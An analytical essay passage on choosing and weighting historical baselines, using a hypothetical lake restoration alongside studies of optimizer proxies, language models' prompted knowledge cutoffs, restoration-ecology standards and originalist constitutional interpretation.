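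Software can make this worse by storing a missing entry as a zero. Suppose our lake has a bed of native mussels today and the 1950 survey lists no mussels. If the surveyors searched for mussels and found none, the bed is probably new. If they only netted fish, their survey provides almost no evidence about mussels. A program that enters 0 in both cases counts the bed as a departure from 1950 and can improve its score by dredging the bed out.

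Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, shows how different the two cases are. Suppose the agency starts out thinking it equally likely that the 1950 lake did or didn't have mussels, and let q be the chance that the survey would have recorded them if they were there. Then

P(mussels in 1950 | none recorded) = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

With a careful mussel survey, where q is 0.95, the probability drops from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. With a fish survey, where q is 0.05, it drops only to about 49 per cent. The agency therefore needs to know who looked, where and with what equipment, as well as what they found.

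### Planning for several pasts

The usual way to handle an uncertain baseline is to keep several candidate pasts, give each a probability, and choose the plan with the smallest average distance:

average distance of plan a = Σ p(b) · d(a, b)

Here p(b) is the probability that b was the real past state, and d(a, b) is the distance between b and the state that plan a would produce.

Suppose the agency is unsure what one marshy corner of the lake was like in 1950. A map from that year marks it as pasture. A sediment core contains reed pollen, but the dating is only good to within 20 years. A retired fisher remembers netting pike there in open water. The agency settles on probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, and scores four plans:

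| Plan | If it was pasture (40%) | If it was reed marsh (35%) | If it was open water (25%) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain it for pasture | 0 | 60 | 100 | 46 |
| Manage it as reed marsh | 50 | 0 | 30 | 27.5 |
| Dredge it to open water | 100 | 40 | 0 | 54 |
| Flood in winter, graze in summer | 20 | 15 | 25 | 19.5 |

Pasture is the most likely past, so an agency that commits to a single baseline drains the marsh. On average, draining leaves the marsh more than twice as far from its real past state as seasonal flooding would. If the relative odds of the other two pasts stay the same, draining becomes the best plan only when the agency is about 74 per cent sure the land was pasture. An optimizer that considered one past at a time would never choose seasonal flooding, because each possible past has another plan that would restore it exactly.

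One possible objection to seasonal flooding is that it matches none of the three pasts, and that the US National Park Service forbids restorers to create combinations that never existed. If the agency accepts this objection, its best plan is reed marsh, and draining is still a poor choice. By the table's figures, a better-dated core is worth up to 19.5 points, because if it settled which past is correct, the agency could pick the plan with a distance of zero.

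The probabilities are judgements, and the calculation leaves out any possible past that nobody thought of. But the agency has to act on some view of 1950, and listing three possibilities reflects its uncertainty more honestly than choosing one.

A range of values can be the right baseline even when the records are perfect. Alagona and colleagues report that spawning runs of southern steelhead, a sea-going trout in California, may have varied by a factor of up to 100,000 from year to year in the most productive streams. An accurate count from one year would therefore be a bad target. Officials often need a number anyway, because they must justify changes to dams and other works that supply water to tens of millions of people.

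### Telling a model to forget

A language model can be asked how people in 1950 saw their lake, or what readers in 1791 took a clause to mean, which is what originalist judges want to know. Its training data includes a great deal of old text, but also later writing that may influence its answer. The easiest fix is a prompted cutoff, an instruction to answer as if the model knew nothing after a given date.

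In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), researchers at UC San Diego and SUNY Buffalo told three models, including GPT-4o, to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The models changed their answers as instructed on about 82.5 per cent of questions about facts and 70 per cent of questions about word meanings, but on 19.2 per cent of questions where a later event had affected the answer only indirectly. For example, a model told to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, since it shouldn't take into account the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

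Better prompts help models keep to a past cutoff date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. They asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. Using both steps raised the average success rate from 72 per cent with a plain instruction to 89.5 per cent. The model still revealed knowledge of the future about one time in ten, on questions that named the event.

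Knowledge that a model doesn't mention may still affect its answers, and this is harder to check. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before 2023. Some questions had been settled before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers. The rest were settled later. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48 per cent of the gap. It closed 91 per cent for business questions and 33 per cent for politics, perhaps because the press covers elections so heavily.

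Li and colleagues tested whether the later questions were just harder by comparing two models on questions from late 2024, which fell before one model's training cutoff and after the other's. They used the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability forecast. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, which could have seen the answers, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, which could not, scored 0.204. The two models scored about the same on questions that neither had seen, so leaked knowledge is a likelier explanation than difficulty.

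The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. In the 2025 tests, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70 per cent of the indirect questions, against about 14 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. But when Asai and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its success on a filtered set of such questions fell from 50.5 to 25.1 per cent. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models leaked more than others, even though about 99 per cent of their written reasoning did not refer to later events. These studies measure different things, and a model can pick the answer that fits the period while information about later events still shifts its probabilities. This is the worrying case for a historical baseline, because a reader can't see the leak in the text.

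Removing the dates from the input doesn't hide the period either. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) reports that a model given undated economic data for 147 months named the exact month in 81 per cent of queries. However, two further tests suggested that the model's forecasts did not draw on this knowledge.

### Training on old text

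Fine-tuning changes a model by training it further on chosen text. In *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues used it to build 18 historical models, a small and a large one for each century from the 13th to the 21st. They wanted to study how moral values change, so that AI systems would not lock in today's values. But they started from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and then used modern conversations to teach the models to follow instructions. They acknowledged that the models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

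Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, measured how well a fine-tuned model can imitate period prose. They first asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905–1914. A separate model trained to date prose dated the results across a wide range, with a peak in the 21st century, and giving GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one didn't help. A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini fooled the dating model. It did less well with human experts, who had to pick the answer from a real period source out of four. They picked the real passage 56 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent. The questions covered topics on which views have changed, such as the disease beriberi, which writers of the period often blamed on a fungus.

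Since then, several groups have trained models from scratch on old text alone. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a model trained on Polish text from before 1918. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model for classical Chinese. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report training a 13-billion-parameter model on text from before 1931.

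*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces a historical model called TypewriterLM and compares it with talkie and three smaller historical models on their knowledge of events. Talkie could date and explain 34.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM 6.2 per cent. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9 per cent of the events after its cutoff. This is far less leakage than prompting allows, but a model that recalls so little from its own period would also fail to recall much of what had leaked in.

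Some later text got through the filter because library catalogues often date a whole journal by its first volume. As a result, TypewriterLM had information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values could also get in, and that these are much harder to detect than events.

A model trained only on old text also has the same gaps as that text. Nearly 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's training data comes from books, mostly American, in Harvard's libraries. A similar model with a 1950 cutoff could at best repeat what authors had published about the lake, and it might well invent the rest. The agency would do better to search the books themselves, where it can see who wrote each claim and when.

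## Deciding which features of the past state count

Even with a perfect record of the lake in 1950, the agency would still have to decide which features to restore. Nobody wants the same water molecules back, and few people would mind if the reeds grew ten metres further along the shore. In the formula d(f(s), f(b)), f determines which features count, and d determines how much weight each one gets relative to the others.

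### Similar in what respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing until someone specifies how they are similar, because any two things are alike in some way. He gave the example of luggage at an airport check-in. A bystander may compare the bags by shape, size and colour, while the pilot cares about weight, and passengers care about who owns each bag and where it is going. Which two bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when.

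Instructions to repeat or restore something have the same gap. In another of Goodman's examples, someone told "Do that again" asks whether to swat another fly or make the same movements. A programmer who asks for Tuesday's folder probably wants Tuesday's file contents. But every file also has a modification date, which some build tools use to decide which parts of a program to recompile. If an agent restores the contents but leaves today's dates on the files, these tools recompile everything, even though the folder looks to the programmer as it did on Tuesday. Lawyers call a version of this problem the level of generality, meaning how abstractly they describe a past practice before applying it to a new case.

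Goodman also noticed that naming the respect makes the word "similar" unnecessary. If two bags are similar in that each weighs 20 kilograms, we can just say that both weigh 20 kilograms. A restoration goal can likewise leave out the year 1950. Once the agency has written down a phosphorus level, a list of fish and a length of reedy shore, an optimizer can pursue these targets without knowing the date. The date remains useful because the agency will probably have missed something, and staff who find a gap can fill it from the 1950 records.

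### Counting every feature equally

One way to avoid choosing features would be to compare two lakes on every feature they could possibly have and count the matches. Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that this count comes out the same for any two different things. He called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling, since by this measure an ugly duckling resembles a swan just as much as one swan resembles another. Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets out a proof, and a lake with four possible states is enough to show how it works:

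1. clean water, with whitefish (the lake in 1950)
2. clean water, no whitefish
3. dirty water, with whitefish
4. dirty water, no whitefish (the lake today)

A predicate is any description that is either true or false of each state. If two descriptions are true of exactly the same states, they count as one predicate. So a predicate amounts to a choice of the states it is true of. Each of the four states can be in or out, which gives 2⁴ = 16 predicates. A predicate that two states share must include both of them, and it can include or leave out each of the other two, which gives 2 × 2 = 4. It makes no difference which two states we pick:

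| True of both state 1 and state 2 | True of both state 1 and state 4 |
|---|---|
| The water is clean | The lake has both clean water and whitefish, or neither |
| The water is clean or there are whitefish | The water is dirty or there are whitefish |
| The water is clean or there are no whitefish | The water is clean or there are no whitefish |
| The lake is in one of the four states | The lake is in one of the four states |

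A lake that has regained its clean water shares four predicates with the 1950 lake, and so does today's lake. In general, any two of n possible states share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. Only an exact return to the 1950 state gives a higher count, because it matches all eight predicates true of that state. An optimizer that counted this way would get full credit for a perfect restoration and none for a partial one, so it would have no guidance for a lake whose original fish are extinct.

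Anyone who wants to exclude the predicates that seem contrived needs a rule for doing so, and Blumson shows that several plausible rules fail. If we count only predicates that are true of some actual thing, any two things still match equally. If we count only the most specific descriptions, such as "clean water, with whitefish", any two different states have nothing in common. Blumson concludes that resemblance depends on shared properties, weighted by how natural or important they are.

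The odd predicates can also matter in practice. If the whitefish died out as the water became dirty, the lake has only been in states 1 and 4, and "both or neither" is true of only those two states. The National Park Service relies on a predicate of this kind when it forbids restorers from combining features that never existed together.

A neutral rule might supply the weights. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) weights each predicate by the length of the computer programs that generate it, so that simple predicates count for more. A temperature-like setting controls how strongly simplicity counts. At one extreme only the shortest description matters, and at the other every predicate counts equally and Watanabe's result holds again.

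However, simplicity depends on the vocabulary. A language could have basic words for "clean" and "matched", where a lake is matched if it has both clean water and whitefish or neither. In this language the 1950 lake is clean and matched, today's lake is dirty and matched, and a dirty lake with whitefish is dirty and unmatched. If we count differences in basic words, today's lake is one step from 1950 and the dirty lake with whitefish is two. In English the counts are reversed. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) presents a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and "grue", Goodman's invented colour word, as cases of relativity that comes from logic and language.

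Goodman considered weighting properties by importance but objected that importance changes with every shift of context and interest. This is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants similarity to be a fixed relation between things. It is less serious for an agency, which has a particular context and can write down its weights for others to dispute.

### Weighing the houses

The hypothetical lake shows how much can depend on the weights. The agency lists phosphorus, whitefish and houses, and it scales each gap so that today's lake scores 1 and the 1950 lake scores 0. A gap of 1 therefore means 32 micrograms per litre for phosphorus and 300 houses for housing. The budget allows one of two plans. Plan A cleans the water and restocks the fish but leaves the houses. Plan B demolishes the houses but closes only half of the phosphorus and whitefish gaps.

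| Gap that remains | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Whitefish | 0 | 0.5 |
| Houses | 1 | 0 |
| Total with equal weights | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Total ignoring houses | 0.1 | 1.0 |

With equal weights, the optimizer chooses Plan B and demolishes 300 homes. If it ignores the houses, it chooses Plan A by a wide margin. If the houses have weight w and the other weights stay at 1, Plan A scores 0.1 + w and Plan B scores 1.0, so the choice flips at w = 0.9. Using equal weights is therefore a value judgment, because it treats removing all the houses as worth as much as removing all the excess phosphorus.

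Technical choices that look unrelated to the houses also move the flipping point:

| Change to the calculation | Plan A | Plan B | Choice flips at w = |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 + w | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Square each gap before adding | 0.01 + w | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Scale phosphorus against a past peak of 80 micrograms | 0.04 + w | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Treat whitefish from other lakes as half a restoration | 0.6 + w | 1.25 | 0.65 |
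| Add water clarity, with the same gaps as phosphorus | 0.2 + w | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Squaring the gaps punishes one large gap more than several small ones, which counts against Plan A. Adding clarity as a feature is perhaps the easiest change to make by accident. Clarity and phosphorus largely measure the same improvement, so listing both counts it twice, and with equal weights the optimizer now chooses Plan A. Blumson similarly warns that when two triangles are compared, having three angles and having three sides should count as one similarity.

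A low weight on the houses protects them only while money is short. With a larger budget, the agency could clean the water, restock the fish and demolish the houses as well. That plan scores higher than Plan A for any w above zero, however small, because no other use of the spare money would raise the score more.

The agency could instead treat losses and additions differently. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a measure of similarity that adds up what two things share and subtracts what is found in only one of them, with a separate weight for each side:

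similarity = θ · (shared) − α · (only in the first) − β · (only in the second)

Tversky wanted to explain why people's similarity judgements often depend on the order of comparison. In experiments, for example, people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea. If the first item compared is the 1950 lake and the second is today's, α weights what the lake has lost, such as whitefish, and β weights what people have added, such as houses. Setting β to zero removes the reward for demolishing houses, but it also removes the reward for clearing excess phosphorus and any invasive species, because those are additions too. The agency therefore still has to decide which additions are damage and which are later work.

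### When a feature is missing from the list

Suppose the agency drops the houses from f. An optimizer then gains nothing from demolition itself, but it also has no reason to spare the houses. If their septic tanks leak phosphorus, demolition may be the cheapest way to clean the water, in which case the optimizer will choose the plan the agency meant to rule out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that an optimizer that settles on a final state leaves every attribute its goal leaves out at the lowest possible value. They note that this may not be a disaster, since the lowest values may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions for when the result is a disaster if a robot pursues a proxy, meaning a score that rises with every attribute it includes but omits some that a person values.

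The theorem requires that, for any level of wellbeing, the set of feasible states at least that good for the person must be compact. Here, this means that the set includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad for the person.

When this condition holds, a robot optimizing any incomplete proxy will push the person's wellbeing to or below any level we name, however low, as long as at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy doesn't guarantee this harm. Given some further technical assumptions, the condition holds, for example, when each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it takes as it grows, which is true of many things people value.

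The lake is a milder case. The losses are limited because the number of birds can't fall below zero and the optimizer stops once it reaches the target. How much the terns lose depends on the cost of reaching that target. Suppose the agency spends 60 million a year on phosphorus and 40 million on protecting nesting terns, and terns are left out of f. If closing the phosphorus gap costs 90 million a year, the optimizer takes 30 million from tern protection and leaves the other 10 million. If it costs 130 million, the optimizer takes all 40 million and still falls short.

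Ecologists have seen narrow targets do this kind of harm. Mongabay's *Updated standards make the case for restoration* (2026) gives an example from George Gann of the Society for Ecological Restoration. A project that aims only to store carbon in forests may produce plantations of a single tree species instead of habitat for many species.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is for the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If it can, any gain in the proxy is a real gain, provided that the proxy values the mentioned attributes as the person does. For the lake, this would mean moving the listed features towards 1950 and leaving everything else as it is now. That is a sensible default, but the agency can't clean the water without changing the algae and whatever eats them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the remedy to be hard to implement, because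 the robot has to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

The other remedy is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot may waste resources, because it could do great harm for a tiny gain before the first revision. The only safe choice then is to switch it off at once. This remedy therefore assumes that the robot wastes nothing and cuts unmentioned attributes only to improve the mentioned ones. Under that assumption, the person should list the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources used. For small enough changes, any improvement in that proxy makes the person better off.

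The guarantee holds only near the state the lake was in when the list was made, so the agency has to update its list as the lake changes. Cleaner water may well be the best use of money when phosphorus is at 40 micrograms, but at 12 micrograms the terns may matter more. If they do, an agency still using its original list would be making the lake worse by its own standards.

### When a feature is on the list by mistake

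A cautious agency that lists every feature it can think of risks including some by mistake. An optimizer will actively pursue those features, whereas it neglects features missing from the list.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple case in which the designer rewards a stepping stone as if it were a goal. An agent can stay in an ordinary state with a true reward of 0, wait at a stepping stone where it loses 1 per step, or go on to a final goal with a large reward, M. After reaching the goal, it has to spend a very long time back in the ordinary state. If the designer mistakenly assigns the stepping stone a reward of M/20 per step, waiting there gives a higher average reward than occasionally collecting M. The agent therefore stays at the stepping stone for good, and its true reward is −1 at every step. The paper shows that even a small mistaken reward for the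 stepping stone can have this effect when the final reward is large enough.

At the lake, the agency might plant reeds because young fish shelter in them. If it also lists "hectares of reeds" as a feature with its own weight, an optimizer could plant reeds over the gravel where whitefish spawn. The score would improve even though the reeds were harming fish instead of helping them.

The houses are at risk whether f omits them or lists them with their 1950 value of zero. The agency can avoid both problems by setting the target at today's 300 houses, so that each demolition adds to the distance. The baseline then uses 1950 for the water and the present for the houses. An optimizer could still demolish a few houses to get a large fall in phosphorus, unless the agency protects them with a fixed rule instead of a weight. But a fixed rule would also protect a derelict house that its owner wants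 to sell to the agency.

### Composition, structure and function

Restoration ecologists usually sort the features of an ecosystem into composition, structure, and function. Composition means which species live there and in what numbers. Structure means how living things fill the space, such as how much ground plants cover. Function means what the system does, such as recycling nutrients or producing new plant matter. The choice among these matters for the lake because its whitefish are extinct. The agency can never fully restore the lake's composition, but if it aims to restore function, another plankton-eating fish might do just as well.

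Success in restoring one kind of feature is a poor guide to success in restoring another. *The species composition—ecosystem function relationship*, a meta-analysis of intact and recovering ecosystems around the world, concludes that neither restoring species composition nor restoring function can substitute for the other. Restorers who aim only at function may create new ecosystems whose species don't resemble those of any reference site.

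*Ecological recovery trajectories of coastal wetlands following oil-well abandonment* (2026) gives a more detailed example from China's Yellow River Delta. At the older restored sites, plant cover had returned to the range of natural wetlands, but the two oldest sites had more plant species than any of the six reference sites. An optimizer that penalized any difference from the reference would treat the extra species as a defect and could improve its score by removing some. If it penalized only shortfalls, it would score the sites as fully restored, even though a species count doesn't show whether the right species have returned.

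One practical response is to measure several variables in each category. *Fast grassland recovery from viable propagules* cites advice to include at least two each for diversity, vegetation structure and ecological processes. The study followed a steep meadow after mowing resumed, and it assessed success only by diversity and vegetation structure. Processes are often harder to measure than plants, so they are probably what an agency is most likely to leave off its list too.

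The most widely used checklist is in the second edition (2019) of the Society for Ecological Restoration's *International Principles and Standards for the Practice of Ecological Restoration*. It lists six key attributes: absence of threats, physical conditions, species composition, structural diversity, ecosystem function, and external exchanges (flows between the site and its surroundings, such as migration and water). Restorers rate each attribute from one to five stars against a reference model, which describes the ecosystem as it would be if it had not been damaged.

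Under "absence of threats" on this list, the lake agency would ask whether the houses harm the lake, which is a better question than whether they stood there in 1950. A house would count against the lake if its septic tank leaked, but not if it had proper drains. The sewage works would presumably count in the lake's favour, because it keeps a threat away. The standards also show the ratings side by side on a wheel diagram, so a reader can see, for example, that a site has five stars for physical conditions and one for species.

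An optimizer, though, needs a way to rank a lake with five stars on one feature and one star on another against a lake with three stars on both. Adding the stars would bring back the problem of weights. The agency could instead judge each lake by its lowest rating, so that good water can't make up for missing fish. But then an extinct whitefish could hold the rating down permanently, and the optimizer would gain nothing from improving anything else.

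The society published a third edition, *International principles and standards for the practice of ecological restoration*, in June 2026. Its expanded framework covers land, inland waters, coasts and the sea, and it keeps reference models and the star system. According to Mongabay, Gann now thinks that projects have to produce actual recovery, not just avoid collateral damage.

### A range in place of a snapshot

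Many ecologists prefer a historical range of variability to a single past state, because ecosystems vary from year to year even when nobody disturbs them. They estimate the lowest and highest values a feature took over a long period and accept anything in between. If the lake's phosphorus ranged from 6 to 10 micrograms in the decades before 1950, any level in that range has a gap of zero, and a level of 14 micrograms has a gap of 4.

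A range keeps an optimizer from fighting natural fluctuations and gives the agency a principled place to stop. But it has a weakness that matters more for an optimizer than for a human manager. An optimizer that minimizes spending would usually stop at the near edge of the range, so it would hold phosphorus at 10 micrograms every year, a level the historical lake reached only in its worst years. California's steelhead runs are a more extreme case because they vary so much from year to year. A river that had its worst historical run every year would be within range but hold very few fish. To prevent this, the agency needs targets for the average and for how often extremes occur, as well as for the limits.

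Setting a separate range for each feature also allows combinations of values that never occurred. The meta-analysis of composition and function avoids this by describing the target as any point within a cloud of reference conditions, where each point represents several features of the same site. It recommends using several reference sites because intact ecosystems varied so much, more in their species than in their functions. A fair target for species would therefore have to be looser than one for functions.

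The length of the period is another choice. A longer record usually widens the range, and a record of a few thousand years may include droughts so severe that almost any modern lake would qualify.

A more serious objection is that climate change may have made the past state unattainable. *Towards a systematic framework to assess restoration success of interventions in coral reef ecosystems* (2026) describes a baseline as only a snapshot of a changing system, and considers a return to historical reef baselines unlikely to be feasible in a warming sea. Using a range of past states doesn't solve this if none of them can be reached now.

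### Restoring processes instead of a state

Shen and Normand (2025), in *Nature restoration legislation means redefining targets and forecasting progress*, propose giving up the reference state as the target and instead identifying which ecological processes are missing and bringing back those that can survive future conditions. At the lake, the missing process might be small animals grazing on algae, or the seasonal flooding of the shore. The restored lake could have different species from the lake of 1950.

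They offer two main reasons. First, a global meta-analysis they cite found that restored ecosystems rarely reach their reference states, and they worry that targets nobody can meet will weaken political support for restoration laws. Second, practice has lagged behind theory. A review they cite found that more than 90 per cent of restoration efforts measured success against present-day reference sites, and only a tiny minority considered future conditions.

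They reject the view that a past state is better purely because it is past, but they still rely heavily on the past to work out which functions a place should have. Their break with baselines is therefore smaller than it first appears, since a process can only be missing in comparison with something. The agency would still need a record of the old lake to learn that its shore used to flood. It would choose a different f, based on processes instead of species, and allow more ways to satisfy it.

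That freedom is risky, because restoring function alone can produce an ecosystem unlike any that conservationists meant to protect. Making targets achievable is also risky, because an agency allowed to choose targets it can achieve has a reason to choose easy ones. The standard could then slip with each revision, as it does when people forget the past.

Shen and Normand would also count a project as successful if an accurate prediction shows it will eventually produce a net benefit. This is reasonable because recovery can take decades and the legal deadlines fall much sooner. But they acknowledge that current methods for predicting a project's outcome before it starts are limited. An optimizer rewarded for predicted recovery would look for projects where the prediction is too optimistic, so someone else should make the forecast and check it against later monitoring.

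### Removing what came later

Once the people in charge of a historic building have chosen its period of significance and decided on restoration as the treatment, the National Park Service calls for them to remove features from other periods. If they are restoring a house to 1820, for example, they would remove a porch added in the 1890s, even if it is a fine one.

Even this rule doesn't require restoring every feature to its past state. Restorers may make limited upgrades to wiring, plumbing and heating, and do other work that building codes require. An 1820 house may have electric light, because the standard is meant to recover the building's form and character while keeping it usable.

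The rule is strict about later work, but it applies only to restoration. Owners may consider restoration when the building's significance in the chosen period outweighs the potential loss of material from other periods, when they have substantial evidence of what the building looked like, and when they aren't planning modern additions. For rehabilitation, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *The Secretary of the Interior's Standards for Rehabilitation* states that most properties change over time and instructs owners to keep changes that have become historically significant in their own right. The same porch would stay if it had acquired that significance.

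So the owners weigh the porch against the 1820 house once, before work starts, and they have to justify the result. An optimizer that gives later work a weight repeats that comparison every time it plans, so it may keep a house one year and remove it the next because removing phosphorus has become more expensive. The lake agency could follow the building standards and decide at the start. If the homes of 300 families outweigh the value of an empty shore, it can restore the water and the fish to their 1950 state and rehabilitate the shore, where the houses stay and their owners fix the drains.

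## What legal originalism settles and leaves open

The lake agency can decide which features to restore before it begins. American judges have less freedom because they must apply words written by people who died two centuries ago, often to things those people never saw. After decades of work, originalists have largely settled how to read the words, but they still disagree about what the words require in a new case.

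### Two claims about old texts

In *The Fixation Thesis* (2015), the legal scholar Lawrence Solum names the two claims that define originalism. The Fixation Thesis is that a text keeps its original meaning, and the Constraint Principle is that this meaning should limit what judges and officials do.

Fixation is a claim about language. Solum compares a constitution to a thirteenth-century letter. "Deer" could mean any wild animal then, so a reader who assumes the modern sense may misunderstand the letter. Similarly, Article IV of the US Constitution promises the states protection against "domestic Violence", which readers in 1788 took to mean riots and uprisings. A judge who used today's meaning would find a federal duty to prevent abuse in the home, which nobody had voted for.

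Constraint is a claim about what judges ought to do, and it doesn't follow from fixation. A historian can work out what a medieval letter meant without feeling any duty to obey it. Solum therefore defends constraint separately in *The Constraint Principle* (2019). He argues that judges who aren't bound by the text make the law less predictable and more political, and can become tyrants. He also argues that constraint is more democratic and transparent than the alternative.

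Critics reject both claims. *The "Fixation Thesis" and Other Falsehoods* (2020) opens with the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's remark that law becomes concrete only "in all its applications". If that is right, a clause's meaning is incomplete when the clause is adopted, because later cases supply part of it. Berger, in *Originalism's Pretenses*, argues that originalists overstate how far their method fixes meaning and constrains judges.

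For a restoration goal, fixation is easier to accept than constraint. Fixation governs how to read the words of the instruction, and constraint requires the optimizer to follow them. Neither determines which features of the past state to restore or how much weight to give each one.

### One clause and a phone

The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". Suppose police arrest a man and want to look through the phone in his pocket. A judge who wants to be faithful to 1791 could interpret that goal in several ways.

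The judge could look for the original intent, meaning what the drafters wanted to achieve. James Madison and his colleagues wanted to stop general warrants, which had let British officers search almost any house for smuggled goods. The judge would ask whether Madison would have objected to police reading a phone. But hundreds of legislators voted for the amendment, perhaps for different reasons, and most left no record of what they thought.

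Most originalists now look instead for the original public meaning, what a competent reader of the time would have understood by the words. *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning* quotes Solum's view that this has been the dominant form of originalism since the mid-1980s. Judges who use it don't have to guess at private thoughts, but they still have to choose which reader's understanding counts. A farmer in 1791 may have taken "unreasonable" to mean excessive, while a lawyer may have taken it to mean contrary to the common law. In *What Is Original Public Meaning*, McGinnis and Rappaport (2024) discuss how lay and legal meanings fit together and find Solum's position inconsistent with the history.

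The judge could also ask how people in 1791 expected the clause to apply. They expected that constables could search an arrested person's pockets without a warrant. If that expectation were binding, the police could read the phone because it was in a pocket. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously required a warrant, reasoning that a phone holds far more about its owner's life than anything people used to carry. Most originalists accept this kind of result, because they treat expected applications as evidence of the words' meaning, not as part of it.

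*Just the Facts Originalism* (Dorf on Law, 2018) objects that if the founders' expectations don't bind anyone, originalists and their opponents will reach the same results in real cases. The objection holds for vague clauses, where those expectations were the most definite part of the historical evidence. But it goes too far as a general claim, as an example in the same post suggests. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in civil suits over more than twenty dollars, and Solum thinks its original meaning might conflict with the rules that now let judges dismiss many cases before trial. Few judges would reach that conclusion by asking what works well today.

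Originalists handle the remaining gap by separating interpretation from construction. Interpretation recovers what the words meant, and construction turns that meaning into a rule that can decide a case. Historians can show that "papers" included private letters, but that doesn't settle whether police need a warrant for a phone that is about to erase itself. Thapar and Masterman describe the "construction zone" as the place where judges decide how to apply a text that doesn't fully determine the answer. They connect it to the scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea of "translation", in which a judge finds the original meaning and then adapts it to the modern situation.

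The size of the construction zone depends on the clause. *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning* notes that the clause giving each state "two Senators" plainly means two. It argues that where the founders disagreed about a clause, there was never a single correct meaning for a historian to find. Similarly, Greene (2016) reports that in practice American interpreters tend to use originalist sources to resolve an ambiguous rule, and other sources to decide how far a broad standard reaches. In the lake agency's instructions, "8 micrograms of phosphorus per litre" is a rule and "its 1950 condition" is a standard, so knowing what the words meant would settle much more about the first phrase than about the second.

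### How abstractly to describe the past

Much of the argument over construction concerns how generally a judge should describe a past practice. The best-known dispute is *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989). Blood tests showed a 98 per cent probability that Michael was the father of a girl whose mother was married to Gerald, but California law presumed that the husband was the father. Michael argued that the Constitution protected his relationship with his daughter, and the justices asked whether American tradition had protected relationships of that kind.

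In footnote 6 of the lead opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that judges should use the most specific tradition that either protects or denies the claimed right. For Michael, this was the tradition about men who father a child with another man's wife, and it gave him no rights. Justice William Brennan, in dissent, would have looked to the tradition about parenthood in general, which clearly protects it. He pointed out that many earlier rulings would have failed Scalia's test. For example, no specific tradition had protected an unmarried couple's use of contraceptives. Scalia replied that Brennan had no reason to choose parenthood over a broader category, such as family relationships or emotional attachments in general. Michael lost, but only one other justice joined the footnote.

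Scalia was right that Brennan needed a stopping point, but it is less clear that Scalia had one himself. Laurence Tribe and Michael Dorf argued in 1990 that a tradition can be specific in more than one respect. Michael H. had lived with the girl for a time and presented her as his daughter. "Fathers who have lived with their child" leaves out the adultery and "fathers of a child conceived in adultery" leaves out the relationship, so neither description is more specific than the other. Goodman's airport luggage example raises the same difficulty.

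Scalia sometimes chose a broader description. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents had pointed a heat-sensing camera at a house from the street. Looking at a house from the street was not a search in 1791, but Scalia wrote for the majority that the agents had searched the house, because judges should preserve the degree of privacy from government that people had when they adopted the Fourth Amendment. In restoration ecology, this would be restoring a function instead of a structure. The cases differ because the Constitution mentions searches but not fathers, but footnote 6 contains no rule for when a judge may use a more general description.

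### The historical test for gun laws

The Supreme Court has built the level-of-generality problem into its test for gun laws. The Second Amendment, also from 1791, protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the justices rejected the usual method of weighing a law's benefits against its burden on the right. A judge now asks whether the amendment's text covers what the person challenging the law wants to do. If it does, the government must show that its law fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns.

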